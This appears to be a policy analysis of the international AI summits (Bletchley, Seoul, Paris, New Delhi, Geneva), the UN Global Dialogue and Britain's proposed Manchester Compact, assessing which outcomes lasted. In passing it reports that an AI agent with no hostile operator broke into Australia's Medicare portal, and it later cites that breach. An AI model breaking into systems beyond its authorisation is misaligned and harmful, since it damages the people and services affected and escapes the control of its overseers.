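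### What critics and supporters made of the summit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities. Some of this would benefit Anthropic commercially, particularly restrictions on chip supplies to Chinese competitors. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, had no such commercial interest and reached a similar conclusion. He said the science required world leaders to take major risks "much more seriously" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

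The statement also disappointed some critics who cared less about frontier models and whose concerns France had meant to bring in. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that governments had not adequately addressed the harms AI was already causing, or the unequal terms on which smaller countries deal with large technology companies. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, thought "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared definition. She said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights, though she welcomed the plan to monitor AI's energy use.

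Supporters of the Paris summit thought the earlier summits had focused too much on remote dangers. An eTrade for all article called Paris a success because it had rebalanced the debate about AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* welcomed the dropping of the word "safety", which had suggested to many people that the British and American institutes were preoccupied with human extinction. In practice, the institutes had been testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and money from Paris were far more important than the communiqué.

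The case for a wider agenda was strongest for developing countries, because a government with no frontier developer can do little about a frontier model but can use cheaper computing power and data in its own language. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and co-chair, spoke of the need not to leave the global South behind, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Seven African countries and the African Union Commission signed the statement, compared with three African countries at Bletchley. The Élysée's copy of the statement lists nine founding members of the new public-interest AI platform, including Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

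Inviting these countries did not necessarily give them much influence over the text. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credited the organisers with including them but called for more detail on their particular problems and more commitments initiated by those countries. The governments at Bletchley had already written about human rights, bias, the digital divide and help for developing countries, even though that meeting concentrated on frontier models.

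France could have widened the subject without dropping frontier risk, as the Seoul ministers had done. Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless advised against recombining the topics at the summit in India. He expected that covering acceleration, social harms and extreme risk together would produce watered-down results on all three, and thought Washington would more easily accept a separate process limited to the most advanced models. The outcome in New Delhi gives his view some support. The US government, which had not signed in Paris, signed the New Delhi declaration, but that text does not mention safety, risk or the United Nations. The environment was another of its reported objections in Paris, yet it signed even though the declaration again mentioned AI's demands on energy and natural resources.

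### Whether Paris caused the shift

Rob Reich of Stanford believes the summit "heralded a major shift" from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*. The order of events helps show how much of that shift Paris could have caused.

| Date | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul use the name AI Action Summit | None in the text |
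| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains the name | "Safety" dwells on risks, and people expect results |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes President Biden's order on AI | Earlier AI policies obstructed American innovation |
| 7 February 2025 | EU governments receive paragraph 5 of the Paris statement in its final wording | Not applicable |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks, and the United States and Britain decline to sign | None from Washington; governance and national security from London |
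| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | To reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| 3 June 2025 | The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To support innovation and protect national security without burdensome regulation |

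The version of the Paris text that the Council of the EU circulated four days before Vance's speech already omitted frontier AI, so the speech can't have removed it. One sentence changed after that. The circulated version said that governments had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final statement they only took note of discussions in international forums. American officials may have influenced earlier drafts, since EU governments were still discussing them when Trump took office. But Bouverot had already set out the French priorities the previous July, when she said she did not know who would win the US election.

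The American change had domestic causes and would have happened without a summit. Trump revoked the Biden order three weeks before the Paris summit. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name in June, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he did not attribute the change to the summit. His department still asked the renamed institute to look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

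Britain announced its institute's new name three days after the summit, probably too soon for the meeting to have caused the change. The prime minister's office had also used the phrase "opportunity and security" when it refused to sign. The refusal and the renaming look like parts of one policy prepared before Paris. That policy differed in tone from the American one, as British ministers presented the new name as a sharper focus on serious risks, while Lutnick mostly attacked regulation.

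For these two countries, then, Paris mainly revealed a change that was already under way. It affected the summit series more directly, because the French programme interrupted the follow-up to Seoul. Another host might have kept a session on thresholds and safety frameworks, although the new American administration would probably have refused to endorse the result. There is little evidence that the other 22 Bletchley countries had all lost interest in frontier risk. They may have accepted the French text because it contained nothing they opposed and because refusing would have embarrassed the host.

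### When the goal changes and the hazard does not

Suppose an airport's owners tell air traffic control to land more aircraft each hour. The new goal doesn't remove the risk of collision, so the minimum separation should still apply while controllers look for faster procedures. But if the owners ask only about the number of landings, staff stop reporting close approaches, and the separation can shrink without anybody abolishing the rule. Leveson warns that organisations under competitive pressure often drift towards higher risk in this way.

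The earlier summits had a goal of understanding the risks of frontier AI and working out when those risks became severe, although they had not established a constraint as firm as minimum separation. In Paris, governments replaced that goal with others such as access, investment and sustainability. The change could have been reasonable if they had learned that the hazard was smaller than they had thought, or had given the work to somebody else.

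The evidence did not support the first reason. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts had just published, described the potential for general-purpose AI to contribute to catastrophic misuse or to "loss of control" scenarios, as Amodei noted. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and French officials were entitled to side with the sceptics, but uncertainty about a hazard is a reason to keep measuring it. As for the second reason, the national institutes were still testing models, and governments could have asked the institutes' network to take over the unfinished work on thresholds, but they did not assign it to anyone in the Paris statement.

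The move from "safety" to "security" may also affect which hazards officials look for. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon is plainly a security threat, but officials could unintentionally overlook a model that escapes its developer's control, because it may have no attacker behind it. The British government did not drop this hazard when it renamed the institute. RUSI quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In New Delhi, however, governments referred only to "security" in general. Four months later, an agent with no hostile operator broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

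## Which summit outcomes lasted

After Seoul, governments stopped writing about frontier risk in their declarations, but the institutes they had set up to study it kept working. This suggests the hypothesis that a summit outcome with its own staff, money or legal basis will outlast one that depends on the next host's text. An outcome is durable if it keeps its content and effect when the host, the government or the wording changes, so a body that survives with a different task is only partly durable.

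### Nine outcomes compared

The table covers the main outcomes of the first three summits and the summit series itself. For the platform and the jobs observatories announced in Paris, the last column records only the launch, though they may well have continued since.

| Outcome | Who was responsible | Money or legal basis | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda on frontier risk (Bletchley) | The governments present, jointly | None | Absent from the Paris and New Delhi texts |
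| Risk thresholds (Seoul) | Ministers, jointly | None | No shared threshold |
| Network of AI safety institutes (Seoul) | Ten members, with Britain as coordinator since December 2025 | National budgets | Active, with its first full testing guide in July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report (Bletchley) | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with staff at the British institute | British government funding | New edition in February 2026 |
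| Company safety pledges (Seoul) | 20 companies | The companies' own staff; laws now cover some of the same duties | 12 had published frameworks by late 2025; four leading developers had weakened pledges to pause by mid-2026 |
| Public-interest AI platform (Paris) | A new organisation, Current AI | About $400 million in pledges at launch | Launched in February 2025 |
| Observatory on AI's energy use (Paris) | International Energy Agency | The agency's own budget | Online since April 2025 |
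| Network of observatories on AI and jobs (Paris) | No lead body in the statement | None in the statement | Announced in February 2025 |
| Yearly meeting | Each host in turn | The host's budget; no treaty | Geneva in 2027, United Arab Emirates in 2028 |

Most of these outcomes continued after the New Delhi summit even though its declaration omits them, which suggests they did not depend on the declarations. The copy of the text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not mention the earlier summits, the institutes' network, the scientific report, the French platform or either kind of observatory. It takes note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but that is a separate project to help laboratories use AI in research.

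The institutes' network continued anyway, and its members met in Seoul five months later. The scientific report had already continued after the subject changed in Paris. Britain released the new edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, and Bengio presented it there. According to Brookings, the report covers model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance how to respond if a model reaches a given capability. So researchers were still working on the subject after ministers had dropped it, although no government was waiting for a proposal.

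The Seoul ministerial statement allows a closer comparison because it contains two plans made by the same governments and expressed with the same verb. Ministers assigned the plan to share testing methods to their AI safety institutes, which have since run joint tests and published guidance. They assigned the plan to identify risk thresholds to no particular body, and it lapsed.

This pair favours the hypothesis, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Governments can share a scoring guide without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. The thresholds also had some staff, since officials at the OECD and the British institute worked on them for months. But those officials had neither a mandate to propose a number nor a government that had to accept or reject it. Staff probably need both for their work to outlast the summit that prompted it.

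### Outcomes that fit the hypothesis badly

The yearly meeting is the clearest counterexample. It has no secretariat, treaty or shared budget, and it continues only if someone agrees to host the next one, yet it already has hosts for 2027 and 2028.

Countries likely volunteer to host the summits, without a treaty requiring it, because they gain a lot from doing so. The Swiss government estimates that the main event in Geneva will cost about 6 million francs, a small sum for a meeting of world leaders. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, according to Brookings, and Nolan reported that the country's IT minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years.

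But the summits have continued without keeping their original purpose. TIME wrote that the series began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, and found that the Paris and New Delhi summits functioned partly as trade fairs. The series' survival and its loss of purpose are probably connected, because hosts can choose the subject, which attracts volunteers but also lets them drop unfinished work.

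The company pledges fit the hypothesis fairly well when each promise is considered separately, although together they look like a second counterexample because they began with no public money or law behind them. The promise to publish a safety framework, which Californian law now backs, has held up better than the promise to withhold dangerous models, which has no such support.

The American institute had staff and a budget, which allowed it to keep testing models after a change of president. But the new administration renamed it twice and changed its instructions, so the government of the day still decided what the tests were for.

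A summit outcome written into a statute should last longer than one that rests on an executive order, though both have a legal basis. President Biden's executive order on AI had legal force but lasted less than 15 months, because his successor could revoke it with a signature. Repealing California's SB 53 would take a vote of the legislature.

Further caution is warranted because four summits are a small sample and the United States has changed administrations only once since the first. Reports also face an easier test of durability than thresholds, because a report lasts if a new edition appears, whereas a threshold lasts only if somebody acts on it.

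Money may not be the cause either, because governments fund what they already want, and those things would tend to last anyway. One way to separate the two explanations is to find an outcome that one government funded and its successor disliked. The American institute comes closest, and its survival suggests that staff and a budget have some effect of their own. Britain is less informative because its governing party and prime minister have changed since Bletchley, but the government has not turned against its institute.

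### The American position in New Delhi

The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the one in New Delhi, although it still opposed international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He urged other countries to avoid international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

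Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". He said that too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear, citing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He argued that policies focused on safety and speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy.

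He supported some regulation. He said the public would trust AI only if there were frameworks to protect people's interests, and that the administration wanted Congress to pass a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He also favoured rules for particular sectors and uses. In terms of a control structure, the United States accepts every level up to the national legislature but objects to adding an international level above it.

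Kratsios offered other countries trade. He announced programmes to help their governments finance and install American AI, to integrate their companies' products into it, and to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. A government that accepted would own its infrastructure and keep sensitive data at home, but would depend on American suppliers for much of the technology.

The New Delhi text was easy to reconcile with this position. Governments called nearly every product voluntary and wrote in the preamble that they would foster a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, said the United States' endorsement of the text, after it had held out in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

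The softer New Delhi text probably helped secure the American signature. Adding the word "voluntary" can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was also non-binding. But the New Delhi text also left out the UN and most of the other subjects to which American negotiators had reportedly objected.

Relations with India, the host, offer another explanation. On the Friday of the summit, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, which Nolan took as a sign that relations were improving after a dispute over Russian oil. American officials had much else to gain from India and little reason to embarrass it over a text that committed them to nothing. Only the negotiating records could show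 which consideration mattered more.

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned catastrophic harm and loss of control. This shows that a text does not have to be soft to attract both countries. The American government had changed by 2026, so the softer text was needed, at most, to get this administration to sign.

The signature did little for the older outcomes, because the declaration doesn't mention them. Its effect on the new ones is not yet known. In New Delhi, governments took note of a charter, several playbooks and voluntary platforms, but did not write down who would run or pay for any of them. India may well run or pay for them itself. If nobody does, the hypothesis predicts that most of these products will be inactive by the Geneva summit.

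### The UN's Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios had criticised, met for the first time five months later. The Paris signatories had endorsed the plan for it, but UN members had already agreed on it in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact. ITU gives its legal basis as General Assembly resolution A/RES/79/325, under which it meets repeatedly. The Dialogue took place even though the New Delhi text does not mention it.

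The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a Commission official said that UN members had never before all gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. At the AI summits, by contrast, the host decides whom to invite.

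The UN's new scientific panel presented its first annual report there. 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that 40 independent experts wrote the report in three months and that it covers AI's opportunities, risks and effects. One of the experts, Song Haitao of the Shanghai AI research institute, told the meeting that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards, and that the rise of AI agents has widened this gap.

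The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Britain funds and could stop funding in a single budget. The panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, though it too needs money and willing experts. Because it covers a wider subject, it has less room to address dangerous capabilities and would not fully replace the report if the report stopped.

However, an outcome can last without providing much control. The resolution asks governments to exchange good practices, share their experience and build common approaches. The co-chairs' summary of the meeting commits no government to anything. CADE lists the recurring themes as the divide between countries with and without AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. This list is broader than the Bletchley agenda, but it omits loss of control and the testing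 of frontier models.

DFRLab had hoped that the Dialogue would supply what was missing in New Delhi, including measurable indicators, transparency rules, and an answer to whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. That answer looks distant, since governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and no host or single government can quietly drop it before then.

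### Preparations for Geneva

The next AI summit follows a month later, on 21 and 22 June. Three weeks before the New Delhi meeting, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the funding and worked closely with India, and that the final decision on the host would come in New Delhi. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, then confirmed the plan to host at a leaders' session there.

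In July the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, announced the summit's dates at the UN Dialogue. He wanted the summit to involve developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

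The Swiss government wants safe use of AI, which brings back a word that governments avoided in New Delhi. Safe use mainly concerns the hospitals, banks and offices that apply AI, whereas the Bletchley governments worried more about what developers build. A hospital can use a chatbot responsibly while the chatbot's developer trains a far more dangerous model. The Swiss government also wants partnerships and initiatives with a lasting effect, but it hasn't yet named any or explained who would maintain them.

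Some Swiss politicians want the Geneva summit to do more. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that it must produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and the capacity to test models, because developers still largely test their own. He wants Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute to become an independent examiner of AI whose findings are accepted abroad. Members from every parliamentary group have put forward a motion calling for this kind of ambition and the money to support it. The government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

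Andrey's best precedent is Basel, where bank supervisors have negotiated rules for more than fifty years. The Basel Committee's rules have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own law. A permanent secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements supports the work, and the committee publishes reviews of how far members have adopted each standard. A non-binding text sets the goal for many national regulators, and the committee learns what they do with it. The AI summits have never combined these elements. Geneva could start small, with a few governments and a modest office, but somebody would have to put the proposal on the agenda well before June.

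### The Manchester Compact

Britain has meanwhile taken the Bletchley agenda to the G20, the group of large economies. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and gave it the central principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

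The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn about the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
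- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Two of these, on incident reports and independent checks, concern the feedback that was missing in the Medicare breach. But "quickly" is too vague to be a constraint. The same announcement includes a more precise example, Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The compact would also need to specify who receives a report when the developer is in one country and the damage in another.

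The proposal's history supports the hypothesis in a way the declarations alone would not show. Burnham based his warning partly on conversations with the AI Security Institute, which Britain had launched at Bletchley, and he asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The latest Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI. After two summits had passed over loss of control, a body with its own staff could still raise it with a prime minister.

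Burnham had other influences besides the institute. He also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he made his announcement soon after a cyberattack on Britain's benefits department that he suspected AI tools had enabled. Faster progress in AI might have brought the subject back even if Britain had never hosted a summit.

The G20 has some advantages over the AI summits. Its membership is fixed, it includes the United States and China, and its next chair after Britain is due to be South Korea, which hosted the summit where ministers planned the thresholds. Analysts in Toronto already score whether members keep their G20 promises. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so a later chair could neglect the compact, much as France neglected the work from Seoul.

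American consent is the most obvious difficulty, because a compact with international standards and outside checks sounds rather like the global governance that Kratsios rejected in February. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. A smaller group, the "coalition of the willing" of the title, may be more realistic. It could agree on firmer terms, as some countries did at the nuclear summits, but without the United States it would have no authority over most of the leading developers.

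The plan also delays a dedicated British AI law until after Britain has sought international agreement, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. If the G20 talks drag on, developers will still have no general duty under British law to accept that offer.
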